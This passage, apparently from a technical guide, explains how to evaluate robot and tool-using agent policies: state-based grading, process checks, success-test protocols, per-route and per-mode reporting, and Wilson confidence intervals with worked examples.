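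For agents that change records in a database, evaluators can compare the database's final state with a target state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes this approach in τ-Bench, a benchmark of conversational agents that use tools. Any sequence of calls that leads to the target state counts as correct. The check doesn't measure efficiency or conversation quality. It can also miss failures on requests for information, because these don't require changes to the database and an agent that does nothing still matches the target.

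Two other methods evaluate the calls without requiring a single correct order. *Prefix Executability* (2026) checks whether each call can run in the state left by the earlier ones, and stops at the first that can't. A sequence of valid calls can still do the wrong thing, so the method also records final success. *EnvFactory* (2026) combines a comparison with reference calls, a check of the final state and a penalty for unnecessarily long sequences. The reference comparison may bring back some of the bias against valid alternatives, depending on how much weight it gets.

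A correct result can come from a poor process. *AgentLens* (2026) classified 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs by coding agents as lucky for this reason. Grading the process can reveal such cases, but *DynSTEER* (2026) notes that most methods still rely on one reference path.

### A protocol for testing a policy

The designers should write down the success test before they see any results. For the obstacle room, the test could be that the robot comes within 10 cm of the goal in 20 steps without touching the obstacle. The test should measure the result directly where possible. Gao and colleagues point out that a closed gripper doesn't show that a robot is holding an object securely. Recording how each run failed also helps. Cowling gave every rollout a 30-second limit and one label, such as "success", "never started" or "grip failed", and corrected 27 of the 1,340 labels after checking the recordings.

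Each rollout should start the way the robot will start in use, including from rest. Starting positions should vary across rollouts but be the same for every policy, because some are much harder than others. In Cowling's tests, success ranged from 22% to 45% across ten placements of the balls. Results from familiar and unfamiliar rooms should be in separate rows. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* uses 250 test cases with obstacle counts that appeared in training, and 30 new maps with counts that did not (6, 10 or 14).

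Further runs should block each common route in turn. The table shows the expected success rates in the obstacle room when a trolley blocks one route. The first two policies don't react to the trolley.

| Policy | Left blocked | Right blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Left 60%, right 40% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Chooses an open route | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average doesn't show the difference between the first two policies, so the report should give a result for each blocked route. *Ergodic Imitation for Adaptive Exploration around Demonstrations* (2026) uses a similar test in simulation. It moves the gaps in a wall to 50 new positions and counts a run as successful if the agent reaches the goal within 1,000 steps. A test like this needs a time limit because a policy that searches at random may eventually reach the goal.

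Evaluations should also report success separately for each mode. Suppose a policy succeeds in 37 of 40 runs, including all 24 on the left and 13 of 16 on the right. The overall rate of 92.5% hides a possible weakness on the right. If the side made no difference, all three failures would fall on the right about 6% of the time, so the designers should run more tests there before drawing a conclusion.

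The number of modes a policy uses is a separate result from its success rate. Datres and colleagues found that a policy can use nearly all of 16 routes and still fail in about half of its runs. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) counts only the distinct strategies in successful runs and gives every model the same number of attempts. ModeBench's diversity measure would also show whether those successes are concentrated in one mode.

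Finally, each success rate needs an interval. Cowling uses the *Wilson interval*, which works well for small samples and rates near 0 or 100%. For a success rate *p* in *n* runs, it is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For ACT's 37 successes in 40 rollouts, *p* is 0.925 and the formula gives

(0.925 + 0.048 ± 0.095) / 1.096,

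or 80% to 97%. The simpler textbook interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would run from 84% to 101%, which is impossible. For the untrimmed Diffusion Policy's 3 successes in 110, the Wilson interval is 1% to 8%, so there is no doubt that ACT did better in these tests.

The formula treats runs as independent, with the same chance of success. That assumption can fail when the runs come from several trained copies of a policy. With 200 demonstrations, Cowling's four copies of SmolVLA differed only in random seed, yet the arm started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts each. Pooling them gives 21 starts in 40 and an interval of 37% to 67%, which contains the observed rate of only one of the four copies. Designers who plan to deploy one copy should test that copy, but if they want to know how well the training method works, they should train several copies and report the result for each.
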